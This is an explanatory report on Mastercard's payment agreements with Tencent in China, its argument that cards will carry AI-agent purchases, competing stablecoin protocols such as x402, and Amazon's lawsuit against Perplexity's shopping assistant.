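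TenPay Global was among the first foreign institutions admitted to the gateway. The company signs up wallets outside the mainland, while Weixin Pay deals with merchants inside the mainland. Tencent therefore has a company at each end of the payment, with officially approved infrastructure in between. The central bank can monitor in one place money that might otherwise enter through dozens of private connections.

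Some wallets from Mastercard might not take this route. In November 2025, Weixin Pay worked with more than 40 foreign wallets, but TenPay Global listed only four that it had finished connecting through the gateway. TenPay Global said it was using the gateway to expand. Tencent has since said it will work with NetsUnion, a Chinese clearing house for online payments, to connect more wallets, Xinhua reported in September.

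### How fast visitors' payments are growing

Spending by visitors to mainland China rose 51.3% in the year to June 2026, according to Mastercard data reported by IT之家. The report does not specify whether the figure covers all visitors or only those who used a Mastercard. From January to August 2026, the number of Weixin Pay payments made from foreign wallets was 81.8% higher than in the same months of 2025, and their value was 80.6% higher, according to Weixin Pay. The average payment therefore shrank by less than 1%, and the growth in value came from more people paying or from people paying more often.

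Tourism explains only part of this. Foreign nationals crossed China's border about 61.3 million times in the same eight months, up 19.5%. If the extra travellers had used wallets as often as earlier ones did, payments would have grown by roughly a fifth. The comparison is rough, because Weixin Pay's figures include a Hong Kong wallet, while the border count of foreign nationals excludes Hong Kong residents. Tencent gave growth rates without the underlying totals, so payments from foreign wallets may still be a tiny share of what Weixin Pay handles.

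The number of connected wallets seems to have grown much more slowly. TenPay Global counted more than 40 wallets in over 10 countries and regions in November 2025. A year later, the figure published with the memorandum was more than 40 wallets in 13 countries and regions. Xinhua counted nearly 50 wallet operators in August, perhaps because it included partners whose customers could not yet pay. Heavier use of already connected wallets probably contributed more to the growth than new wallets did, although one large new wallet such as PayPal can add more to it than ten small ones.

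These numbers show that demand was rising quickly before Mastercard and Tencent signed their agreement. They also suggest that Mastercard could help by extending coverage beyond the thirteen countries and regions. Wallet Pay has customers in parts of Africa and Latin America where TenPay Global named no partners in 2025.

### Sending money to a Weixin Pay balance

The memorandum's second area is remittances through Mastercard Move. Mastercard sells this service mainly to banks and transfer companies, so the sender may never see Mastercard's name.

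Suppose a worker in Chicago wants to send $500 to her mother in Hunan. She enters the amount and her mother's details in the app of a bank that uses Mastercard Move. The bank checks her identity, takes the $500 plus its fee, and sends the instruction to Mastercard Move, which routes it to TenPay Global. TenPay Global runs its own checks on the transfer. At 7 yuan to the dollar, ignoring any exchange-rate margin, her mother receives ¥3,500 in her Weixin Pay balance or on a linked bank card.

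The last step, the transfer into Weixin, is available at all hours and can take as little as a minute, with identity and compliance checks that take milliseconds, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's report *騰訊與銀聯就跨境滙款合作 資金直滙入微信錢包*. These times are the best case for TenPay Global's service in general. A transfer through Mastercard Move could take longer if the sender's bank holds it for a check. Once the money arrives, the mother can spend it from her phone straight away, without collecting cash.

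Mastercard wants this business because it brings in revenue that doesn't depend on card purchases. In *Mastercard, Visa bolster cross-border pay; Worldline sheds more units*, Adams connects the strategy to regulators' pressure on interchange fees and the growth of other ways to pay. But the Chinese market is small compared with Mastercard's overall business. Personal remittances to China were about $31.4 billion in 2024, according to World Bank figures Tencent cited when the service was announced. That is a little over 1% of the $2.5 trillion in payments Mastercard handled in the third quarter alone.

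Visa (2023) announced a similar service for Weixin users two years before Mastercard did. TenPay Global already works with more than 60 banks and transfer companies and accepts money from over 150 countries and regions, so a sender without Mastercard Move may well have another route. The new agreement could still bring in banks that have no direct contract with TenPay Global. UnionPay's memorandum with Tencent also covers transfers out of China, while the plans reported for Mastercard cover only transfers into the country.

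### What foreign card networks may do in China

Chinese rules treat a foreign visitor's card differently from a Chinese resident's yuan card. A network that only clears cross-border payments on foreign-currency cards generally doesn't need to set up a clearing institution in China, according to 央视新闻's *金融开放再加码！Visa获批在华筹备银行卡清算机构* (2026), an explainer by the state broadcaster CCTV. Visitors could therefore use foreign Visa cards there long before Visa had any prospect of a licence. To clear payments on yuan cards, a network needs approval to prepare a clearing institution, then a licence to open it.

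UnionPay received its licence in 2019. The three American networks have reached different stages:

| Network | Approval to prepare | Licence | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 2018 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Mastercard | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Visa | October 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |

Mastercard operates in China through a joint venture with NetsUnion that opened in May 2024, according to *开放新进展，又一家国际卡组织获批“进场”* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Tencent plans to work with NetsUnion, a clearing house, on foreign wallets, so Mastercard's joint-venture partner may handle part of the visitors' scheme.

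Xinhua's *China approves Visa subsidiary application to establish bank card clearing institution* (2026) reported that Visa has a year to finish its preparations before it can apply to open. Visa signed its own agreement with Tencent less than three weeks after that approval, without a licence. Mastercard therefore doesn't seem to have needed its licence to reach its agreement, and the licence gives it no obvious advantage in payments by foreign visitors. The licence does give Mastercard an advantage in cards for Chinese residents, because Visa can't yet offer competing cards in yuan.

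Even there, a licence-holder still has to win customers and shops. "It will take investment. It will take time," Miebach told analysts in 2024, a few months after the joint venture opened. He warned that "acceptance will be difficult" against China's domestic networks, as reported in Digital Transactions' *Mastercard Looks for Growth Across a Widening Field*. Wang Pengbo, an analyst at the Chinese consultancy Botong, told 上海证券报 in October 2026 that the domestic clearing market had largely taken shape. He advised foreign networks to look for specialised business rather than attempt the whole retail market.

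The Tencent agreement would let Mastercard reach Weixin Pay's merchants without having to persuade each one to accept its cards. Mastercard would concentrate on moving money across the border, where the foreign banks and wallets it works with are most useful.

### AI agents in the Tencent agreement

Agent payments are the exploratory part of the memorandum. In its report, IT之家 names only Mastercard products for this part, such as Agent Pay, and mentions no Tencent assistant that would do the shopping.

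Tencent's candidates for a shopping agent are an assistant called Yuanbao and a newer agent called WorkBuddy. A 财新网 headline of 29 October reported that the company had connected several of its products for AI agents. Such connections might let an agent find a file or look up a shop, but they don't by themselves give it permission to spend. Nothing announced with the memorandum would let Yuanbao or WorkBuddy buy anything with a Mastercard. What an agent could buy, how much it could spend and whether the user would have to approve all remain open.

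A useful first application would be ordering dinner for a visitor who can't read Chinese. An agent inside Weixin could find a restaurant, fill in the order and present a Mastercard token for the visitor to approve. Weixin Pay would first have to accept that token, as it would for a purchase through ChatGPT. If a Shanghai resident ordered the same dinner with a yuan Mastercard, the payment would be domestic and Mastercard's joint venture would clear it. A single agent service might therefore need two payment routes.

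Tencent has some experience with Mastercard's tokens. Mastercard (2025) announced in December that it would add them to Tencent MIDAS, which processes payments outside China for games and other digital entertainment. People rather than agents make those purchases, but the work covers part of what Agent Pay needs.

Mastercard's work on agents with Ant International appears to be further along. In September 2026 the two companies and Visa started a project on common ways to identify and verify AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026). They call the framework Know-Your-Agent, after banks' "know your customer" checks. Each network or wallet would keep its own risk controls, so it could still refuse a payment from a verified agent.

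On 19 November, Mastercard and Ant International announced demonstrations of how to verify an agent's identity and authority in everyday purchases and business payments (Thailand Business News, *Mastercard and Ant International Advance Trusted Agentic Commerce in Asia Pacific*, 2026). These demonstrations are far from a service that any Alipay user can turn on, but they go further than anything in the Tencent memorandum.

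Mastercard's May agreement with JD.com is closer to its agreement with Tencent. The companies said they would "explore opportunities" for consumers and businesses to buy through agents using Agent Pay. Mastercard described more definite plans for foreign visitors, including wider acceptance of foreign cards and easier tax refunds in JD.com's online and physical shops. Unlike a payment company, JD.com has its own stock and deliveries, so an agent buying from it could get the price, availability and delivery date from one seller.

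The most detailed plan comes from Yeahka, a smaller payment company listed in Hong Kong. It signed an agreement with Mastercard on 19 November, according to 财讯网's *移卡与Mastercard签署合作协议，共同探索AI Agent商业交易* (2026). In Yeahka's example, a customer asks an agent in Mastercard's app for a coffee. The agent finds nearby shops and shows their drinks and prices. The customer chooses the cup size, beans and roast in conversation, and the agent creates the order. Once the customer authorises the payment, the agent pays through Yeahka's service, YeahPay. The companies have not announced when customers could use this, and it may launch outside China first because YeahPay mainly serves foreign markets.

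Tencent could offer agents far more shops than Yeahka can, so its cautious wording matters more. Regulation may partly explain the caution. In August, Lu Lei of the People's Bank of China called for rules and standards to come first in agent payments, according to another 财新网 headline. Weixin Pay depends on the central bank's approval for its main business, so it has little reason to let agents spend foreign visitors' money before those rules exist.

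## The case for AI agents paying by card

Michael Miebach made his fullest case for cards on Mastercard's results call of 30 July 2026, when an analyst asked whether some purchases by AI agents would need stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Miebach replied that agents would change how people search for goods, but merchants would still want wide reach and a predictable way to be paid. "We really believe that cards will prevail in that world," he said, according to StatementDog's transcript, *萬事達 (MA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

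Together with what he had told investors in October 2025, the argument runs as follows:

1. Merchants already accept cards, so an agent with a card can buy from most online shops.
2. Shoppers keep the credit, rewards and protections that come with their cards.
3. The banks that issue cards already screen payments for fraud and can screen an agent's payments too.
4. An AI company can therefore offer purchases without building a payment system or running its own fraud and dispute departments.

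These steps mostly describe things that exist today. The conclusion that cards will prevail is a forecast, because it also depends on shoppers wanting their agents to pay with the cards they already have.

### Acceptance and fraud screening

The strongest argument for cards is that many merchants already accept them. Rijo reports that banks had issued 3.8 billion Mastercard and Maestro cards by the end of September 2026. Miebach put the number of places that take them at roughly 150 million, according to *Mastercard Incorporated* (2025), a transcript of the October 2025 call. When an analyst asked what a competitor would need to match this, Miebach listed knowledge of local rules, local partners, an easy experience for the shopper and security. "It's difficult to do and it took a long time to build it," he said. A new payment method for agents would start with few merchants, and merchants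 have little reason to add a method that few shoppers use.

It is an overstatement to say that cards work almost everywhere. Mastercard estimates that only about a third of consumer transactions are made by card, and in Mexico more than 70% of consumer payments are in cash. This matters less for agents, which mostly buy online, but many online shoppers in Europe and Asia pay by bank transfer or digital wallet. A shop that takes cards may also block the agent before it reaches the checkout.

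Fraud screening also exists already, as do the payment tokens that Agent Pay adds to it. Tokens accounted for more than 40% of the transactions Mastercard routed in the second quarter of 2026, so banks and merchants handle them every day. But banks may not judge agents as accurately as they judge people, because their fraud software was trained on purchases by people. An agent that buys from three unfamiliar shops at four in the morning may look like a thief. Banks will need experience with ordinary agent purchases before they can reliably distinguish them from fraud.

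### What shoppers keep

Card protections probably matter more when software chooses the shop, because the user has had less chance to notice that something is wrong with it. Suppose an agent orders a $900 sofa from a shop its user has never heard of, and the shop closes before delivering it. The user can dispute the charge if the agent paid by credit card, but may have to pursue a bankrupt company for the money if the agent sent a bank transfer.

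Mastercard's zero-liability policy protects cardholders from payments they did not authorise. An agent's mistake is harder to classify, because the shopper did authorise the agent. In October 2025 Miebach called this "the tricky part" and asked who could prove whether the shopper or the merchant was right. By July 2026 his answer was Verifiable Intent, the signed record of what the user authorised. He said it would let a shopper challenge a purchase by saying "I never wanted to buy this", and the usual chargeback process could then begin, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power Agentic Commerce* also reports.

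The same record could defeat the shopper's claim. Mastercard owns Ethoca, which shows cardholders the details of a purchase they are disputing to help them recognise it as their own. Miebach suggested doing the same with a record of the user's chat with the agent. Someone who signed loose limits might then lose a dispute that they would have won if the merchant had no evidence. Shoppers have the right to dispute card payments, but it is not yet known whether this right will protect them equally well when an agent does the buying.

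### Whether shoppers will want the same card

Rewards give shoppers a reason to care which card an agent uses. Someone whose card pays back 2% gets $2 on a $100 order and would lose it if the agent paid another way. Credit matters too, especially to people who can't pay for a large purchase until the end of the month.

Phone payments offer two opposite precedents. Apple Pay, the payment service on iPhones, lets people load the cards they already have, so banks and card networks still handle the payments. In China, Weixin Pay and Alipay signed up merchants themselves, and the bank card became just one way to fund payments in an app. ChatGPT's position in the United States is closer to Apple's, since American shops already take cards and OpenAI has not built its own payment network.

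The forecast depends heavily on who sets the default payment method. If a user never tells the agent how to pay, the AI company can suggest a method, and it may prefer one that costs less or earns it a commission. The forecast therefore looks safest for large purchases, where people notice their rewards and want protection, and weaker for routine orders such as washing powder, which a user may stop checking after the first month.

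Miebach limits the forecast to purchases by shoppers and by companies' purchasing agents. He excludes agents that buy data or computing time from other software, often for tiny amounts and at great speed. Mastercard has a separate product for these purchases, Agent Pay for Machines, which records the transaction but can settle it outside the card system. More than 30 companies took part at its launch, including Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

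### What Mastercard earns on a $100 purchase

Mastercard had revenue of $9.81 billion between July and September 2026, 14% more than a year earlier. Services such as fraud prevention and data analysis grew 19% and made up about 41% of the total. Revenue from the payment network rose 11%, partly because of higher prices, according to Morningstar's *Mastercard 3Q Profit Rises on Payment Network, Services Growth* (2026). Cardholders spent or withdrew $2.95 trillion in the same three months, which Mastercard rounds to $3.0 trillion. Dividing revenue by this volume gives a rough average:

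| Source of revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | Per $100 of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Payment network | $5.75 billion | 19 cents |
| Services | $4.06 billion | 14 cents |
| Total | $9.81 billion | 33 cents |

The volume includes cash withdrawals. If Mastercard earned nothing on those, its network income would be about 23 cents per $100 of purchases. Fees also vary widely around this average, because Mastercard charges more when the card and the shop are in different countries. An agent that searches foreign shops as readily as local ones could therefore be especially valuable to the network.

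However, if a shopper who would have typed in a Mastercard number lets an agent pay with the same card, the network still earns the same 19 cents. Agents add to network revenue only if they bring in purchases that people would otherwise have paid for another way or not made at all, or if they split spending into more payments. To raise network revenue by 1%, they would have to bring Mastercard about $30 billion of additional purchases each quarter.

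Mastercard's executives expect AI agents to increase the number of card transactions. Sachin Mehra, then the finance chief, called agent payments a "transaction multiplier" in May 2026, according to TIKR's *Mastercard CFO at JPMorgan*. Miebach had said in October 2025 that an agent might recommend goods from several merchants to a person who would otherwise have bought everything at one shop. Mastercard charges partly by the transaction, so three orders of about $33 can earn it more than one of $100. It has seen a similar effect on public transport, where passengers who tap a card for each ride make dozens of small payments instead of one monthly payment.

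Mastercard also hopes to take business from local payment systems in Europe and Asia. Miebach argued in 2025 that the operators of these systems would find it very hard to build the identity checks and dispute tools that agents require. This advantage may not last, because card networks are developing some of these tools with wallet companies such as Ant International.

Mastercard has a reason to promote cards even if agents don't generate any new purchases. If agents moved existing card spending to bank transfers, Mastercard would lose its 19 cents per $100 and sales of many of the services it offers alongside card payments.

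### Selling fraud and identity services

Mastercard can sell more services on a $100 order placed by an agent than on an ordinary one. The merchant wants to know whether the agent is registered and whether the customer is real. The bank wants a fraud score, and both may later want a record for a dispute. Miebach said in October 2025 that Mastercard had begun to charge for services built around tokens. The company does not publish prices for agent purchases, but about 60% of its services revenue is linked to activity on the network. That share comes to roughly 8 cents per $100 of volume, on top of the 19 cents from the network itself.

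The other 40% includes work such as consulting, which Mastercard can sell before agents buy anything. In January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Suite, which lets merchants build a shopping assistant and set rules for stock, profit margins, promotions and tone of voice. Mastercard is also planning "insight tokens", which would use its spending data to help agents make recommendations.

Miebach compares the change with the move from physical shops to websites, which created demand for security that in-person payments had not needed. Fraud prevention is already a large market for Mastercard. The company estimates that its threat-intelligence service prevented $172 million of fraud in its first three quarters by finding more than 7 million payments that thieves had used to test stolen cards.

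Mastercard therefore benefits when agent payments are complicated. American Banker's *Mastercard makes agentic AI a star of its services strategy* reported in 2025 that Mastercard's leaders expected this complexity to create a new line of business. They may be right about the risks, but Mastercard has little reason to play them down because it sells services to address them. According to PYMNTS, the recent growth in services also came partly from projects that Mastercard finished early, which let it count the revenue in the third quarter.

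### What Visa and the banks stand to gain

Visa has much the same interest as Mastercard, on a larger scale. Its revenue for April to June 2026 rose 14% to $11.6 billion, and its quarterly payment volume passed $4 trillion for the first time, according to StatementDog's *Visa Inc. (V) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Its services revenue grew 34%, much faster than Mastercard's.

Issuing banks have more money at stake on each purchase than either network. In the earlier example of a $100 order, the issuer received $1.80 in interchange, more than nine times Mastercard's average network income. On a credit card, the issuer can also earn interest if the customer doesn't repay the whole bill. Interchange helps pay for the rewards that make customers want the card, so a bank that loses purchases to another payment method may also struggle to keep those customers.

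Banks also bear costs, because they handle complaints when an agent buys the wrong thing and may have to absorb some fraud losses. Taking part in Agent Pay still makes sense for a bank that expects its customers to use agents anyway, because the bank can tell from a token when an agent is paying.

Mastercard competes for banks by paying them rebates and incentives to issue its cards. These payments rose 18% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mastercard Q3 2026* (2026). An AI company that could steer millions of purchases towards one card brand might eventually ask for similar payments.

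### How OpenAI earns from shopping

OpenAI has three ways to earn from people who shop with ChatGPT, and only one depends on a completed purchase. When it introduced buying inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on each completed order and that shoppers would pay nothing extra. If that fee were 2%, OpenAI would earn $2 on a $100 order, about ten times what Mastercard's network earns on that order. In spring 2026, OpenAI shifted its focus to helping people find products and let merchants use their own checkouts, so the fee may now matter less.

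Advertising is the second source of revenue. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States for people on the free version and the cheapest paid plan. Someone comparing running shoes is valuable to advertisers even if they later buy the shoes in a shop with cash. Subscriptions are the third source, because a shopping agent that saves people time gives them another reason to pay for ChatGPT, whichever card they use.

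OpenAI can earn all of this income without favouring cards over other payment methods. Cards are useful to it because they let it offer purchases quickly and leave much of the difficult work to others. Under its Agentic Commerce Protocol, OpenAI doesn't have to hold shoppers' money, sign up banks or decide which payments look fraudulent. Before earning anything from its own payment system, it would need licences in many countries and would have to persuade merchants to join.

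OpenAI's interests could still diverge from Mastercard's. OpenAI has an incentive to support every popular payment method, because shoppers who can't find the one they prefer may abandon the order. Mastercard wants agents to keep paying by card. The partnership suits both companies as long as most ChatGPT users want to pay by card.

### What Mastercard has told investors

In October 2025, Miebach said, "Agentic commerce is here, and we're at the center of it." A Morgan Stanley analyst asked how investors should track its growth and its contribution to the business. Miebach replied at length about security, merchants and disputes but gave no number. When another analyst asked whose business Mastercard might take, he said the nearest opportunity was competing with local payment systems, and he defined near term as "in the next year, possibly".

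He was more cautious early in 2026. "It's early days, but we are ready," he said, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Leans Into Agentic Commerce and Stablecoins While Card Volumes Rise*. In July he again spoke of "early days", but he called worldwide interest "energizing" and predicted that agents would produce additional transactions. On the same call, Mehra said second-quarter results had beaten expectations because of a smaller effect than feared from conflict in the Middle East, more spending from Venezuela and strong demand for services. He did not mention agent payments as a reason for those results, or for the company now expecting growth nearer the top of its range for the year.

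By October 2026, the year Miebach had mentioned was over. He could now name OpenAI as a partner, and Agent Pay had spread from two American banks to cardholders in many countries. But Mastercard still gave no revenue figure for its AI shopping tools in its third-quarter results. Companies can leave out a business too small to affect their totals, and at 19 cents per $100, agents could be buying billions of dollars' worth of goods without visibly changing Mastercard's revenue.

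## The case for other ways to pay, and merchants' objections

Miebach's forecast that cards will prevail leaves out software that buys from other software. An agent preparing a market report might need one article from an archive, one share price and a few seconds of computing time, each for a cent or less. Supporters of stablecoins expect agents to make huge numbers of these purchases and argue that cards can't handle them cheaply. Most online merchants already take cards, but some object to having an AI company between them and their customers, and a few don't want outside agents in their shops at all.

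### The argument for stablecoins and bank payments

Card processors usually charge an online merchant a percentage of the price plus a fixed amount. The fixed amount barely matters on a pair of shoes, but it can be many times the price of a one-cent article. Card payments may also take a day or more to reach the merchant, so a business whose agents sell data and buy computing power all day would need spare cash to cover its purchases in the meantime.

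Gagan Mac of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, says agents can make payments that "clear in seconds for a fraction of a cent" (Linux Foundation, 2026). Stablecoins can also save agents from opening accounts. Without them, an agent that needs one fact from each of 50 websites might have to register and store a card 50 times.

Direct payments from a bank account may be the stronger rival to cards for ordinary shopping. Instant payment systems such as Brazil's Pix and India's UPI move money between accounts in seconds and generally cost merchants less than card payments, which took $2.50 of the $100 order in the earlier example. An agent could also handle the steps that make bank transfers tedious for people, such as copying an account number. In October 2025, OpenAI joined a pilot in India that let people pay through UPI inside ChatGPT.

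### How an agent pays with x402

Coinbase created x402 as an open protocol for paying over the web. The name comes from a status code. Web servers answer each request with a number, such as 404 for a missing page, and the web's designers set aside 402 for "Payment Required", but websites hardly ever used it. Suppose an agent wants to read an article that costs one cent. Base's *x402 payments*, a guide from the blockchain that Coinbase started, and the developer documentation from Circle describe much the same sequence:

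1. The agent requests the article, as a browser would.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the accepted token, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software signs a payment on those terms. The agent then repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server verifies the payment, usually through a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain.
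5. The server sends the article and a confirmation of the payment.

This takes seconds, and nobody has to approve the purchase. The agent's owner must put money in the wallet beforehand, so the balance limits what a faulty agent can lose. For a fixed-price purchase, the signature covers one amount and one recipient, so the seller can't use it to take more.

### What a one-cent purchase costs

Card processors commonly charge small online merchants in the United States a fee such as 2.9% plus 30 cents per sale. On a one-cent article, that fee comes to just over 30 cents, so the seller loses about 29 cents. The fee exceeds the price of anything sold for less than about 31 cents.

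Coinbase's facilitator handles the first 1,000 blockchain transactions each month for free and charges a tenth of a cent for each one after that. The seller of the one-cent article would keep 0.9 cents, before the blockchain's own fee, which Coinbase lists separately. The table leaves out that fee and assumes the seller has used up the free transactions.

| Purchase | Card at 2.9% plus 30 cents | Coinbase's charge |
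|---|---|---|
| One article for 1 cent | 30.03 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 1,000 such articles, each paid for separately | $300.29 | $1.00 |
| 1,000 such articles, paid for in one transaction | 59 cents | 0.1 cents |
| One order for $100 | $3.20 | 0.1 cents |

The third row shows the best argument for cards. If the seller keeps a running bill and charges the card once it reaches $10, the card costs less than 1,000 separate stablecoin payments. Cloud-computing companies already bill their customers this way. But the seller then has to open an account for the agent and trust its owner to pay, neither of which x402 requires. Cards are therefore workable for thousands of purchases from a regular supplier, though impractical for a single tiny purchase from a stranger. Coinbase also offers batched stablecoin payments, which would cost even less than the single card charge.

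Coinbase's facilitator has processed more than 100 million x402 transactions worth about $28 million, according to Stablecoin Insider's *How to Price an x402 API in USDC*. The average payment was therefore about 28 cents, less than the 31 cents that the assumed card charge would add. BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members* reports about 35 million transactions worth $10 million on the Solana blockchain, a similar average.

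These amounts are still tiny. At their third-quarter rate, Mastercard's cardholders spend or withdraw $28 million in about 75 seconds. Much of the x402 volume also comes from trials and pilots, according to PaymentsJournal's *Industry-Backed x402 Foundation Is Aimed at Agentic Commerce Gaps*, so the transaction count is weak evidence that agents are buying things their owners need.

The saving on a $100 order is larger in dollars, at more than $3, but it goes to the merchant, while the shopper gives up rewards, credit and the right to a chargeback. Stablecoin Insider points out that nobody can reverse a settled USDC payment through a card network. Merchants would probably have to offer a discount to persuade shoppers to switch. On a one-cent purchase the missing chargeback hardly matters, because a dispute would cost more than the article. However, an agent stuck in a loop could buy a million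 one-cent articles, and its owner would have no simple way to recover the $10,000.

### Agent Pay for Machines

Mastercard has accepted much of this argument. On 10 June 2026 it launched Agent Pay for Machines for payments between programs, "some only fractions of a cent" (Mastercard, 2026). In one of its examples, an entrepreneur tells an agent to put a new flower shop online within a set budget. With an assumed budget of $50, the purchases might go like this.

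The agent first needs a credential so that sellers can recognise it. Mastercard says Verifiable Intent will support this step. The entrepreneur then sets the spending rules, including a $50 budget, and software enforces them on every payment. The agent makes 303 purchases without individual approval: a domain name for $12, hosting for $20, a checkout page for $10 and 300 images at two cents each, for a total of $48. If it then tries to buy a $5 logo, the software blocks the payment because only $2 remains.

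The sellers can receive payment through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins, and Mastercard promises "guaranteed settlement" across all three. It would make sense to pay for the hosting by card and the two-cent images in stablecoins, but Mastercard has not described how the service chooses between them. On its card network, Mastercard guarantees the payments that banks owe each other, so a merchant's bank gets its money even if the issuer fails. The announcement doesn't explain who would guarantee a stablecoin payment, or what the guarantee would cost.

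Mastercard has since moved further in this direction. It bought BVNK, a London company that processes stablecoin payments for businesses, and in September it partnered with Alchemy, which supplies blockchain infrastructure to apps and AI agents. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026), citing a post by Alchemy, reported on 17 September that Mastercard would introduce a payment option for agents that week. Joe Lau, Alchemy's co-founder, had predicted in June "an economy where most transactions never involve a person at all", and both companies now sell technology for such an economy.

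With these steps, Mastercard concedes that many small payments between programs won't go by card, but it still wants to supply the identity checks, the spending limits and the guarantee. It may struggle to earn much from them. Mastercard earned an average of 33 cents per $100 of volume in the third quarter, and at that rate it would need about 30,000 one-cent purchases to earn a dollar. It has not published a price for Agent Pay for Machines, so sellers can't yet compare it with Coinbase's fee of a tenth of a cent.

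### Who controls the rival specifications

Coinbase gave the x402 protocol to the x402 Foundation, which began work under the Linux Foundation on 14 July 2026 with 40 members, including Mastercard, Visa, American Express, Google and Stripe. The protocol now allows for card payments as well as stablecoins. As a member, Mastercard can influence a specification that began as an alternative to its network.

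Several other specifications cover neighbouring parts of a purchase:

| Specification | Who is behind it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | x402 Foundation, with 40 members | Lets a website request a payment and an agent make it |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Stripe and Tempo, a payments blockchain that Stripe helped to start | Largely the same as x402 |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, with the FIDO Alliance now drawing on it for a common standard | Records what the user allowed the agent to buy |
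| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Lets a merchant recognise an approved agent |

Most of these can work together. An agent could identify itself to a shop with Visa's protocol, prove its user's permission with Google's AP2 and then pay through x402. Google and Coinbase have built an extension that lets AP2 use x402 for stablecoin payments.

x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol compete most closely, because a seller needs only one of them to charge an agent for a web page. Even so, the companies involved are supporting more than one system. Stripe belongs to the x402 Foundation, and Tempo said in June that it was working with Mastercard to make the Machine Payments Protocol compatible with Agent Pay for Machines. Visa's protocol overlaps with Agent Pay's register of agents, but both use signed web requests, and a company such as Cloudflare can check both kinds of request for a merchant.

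An open specification can still leave one company with most of the business. BIIA questions whether x402 can stay neutral while Coinbase's facilitator is the dominant default. Anyone may run a competing facilitator, but developers tend to use the one in the instructions. Similarly, Mastercard and Visa can share specifications because they expect to earn money from the services around them.

### Fees and lost contact with customers

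For many merchants, the cost of selling through an AI company matters more than the choice between cards and stablecoins. American retailers have fought card fees in court for about two decades. If an AI company takes a fee on completed orders, as OpenAI proposed in 2025, the merchant pays it on top of the card fees.

Suppose a shop has $10 left from a $100 order after paying for the goods and delivery. Card charges of $2.50 and an assumed 2% fee to the AI company reduce this to $5.50. If the agent brought a new customer, the shop still gains $5.50, and it might have spent more than $2 on advertising to find that customer itself. But when a regular customer starts ordering through an agent, the shop loses $2 on a sale it would have made anyway. With these figures, the shop gains overall only if at least 27 of every 100 orders from agents are ones it would not otherwise have received.

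Merchants also risk losing information about their customers. On its own website, a shop can see which products a customer compared and which ones they left in the basket, and it can suggest others. An agent may send the shop only a finished order, while the AI company learns what the customer considered and could use that to recommend a competitor or sell adverts. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes an industry-wide fight over who controls the shopping experience and the customer relationship.

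Mastercard and OpenAI can answer part of this objection. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant still knows who bought what, and Agent Pay can identify a returning customer. But neither gives the merchant a record of what the customer considered and rejected. A little-known shop may gladly accept these terms, because it has far fewer visitors to lose than a shop that millions of people visit directly.

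### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon has gone furthest in refusing outside agents. Its main opponent in court is Perplexity, an AI search company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon said that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated 31 October, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, and it sued a few days later.

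Amazon's strongest argument is that a shopping agent needs its consent as well as the customer's. A customer can let an agent use their account, but Amazon owns the shop, and customers have agreed to its rules. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also argues that an agent inside a customer's account creates security risks and bypasses recommendations that Amazon has spent decades refining. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that visits by software also complicate Amazon's advertising, because Amazon has to filter them out before charging advertisers.

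Perplexity replied that the customer is the one visiting Amazon and may use any tool to do so, and it called the legal threats "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025). *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts. Amazon earned $68 billion from adverts in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026). An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product doesn't need sponsored listings, so Amazon has a commercial motive for blocking agents, though its security concerns could still be valid.

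The courts have so far considered only whether Perplexity must keep its assistant off Amazon while the lawsuit continues. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court in California ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon through the assistant, because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if customers had. About a week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

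On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. The law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that the court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's computer then contacts Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly, the judges concluded that the user was probably the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the assistant might not choose the best price or product.

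Judge Milan Smith wrote that the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon challenged this ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

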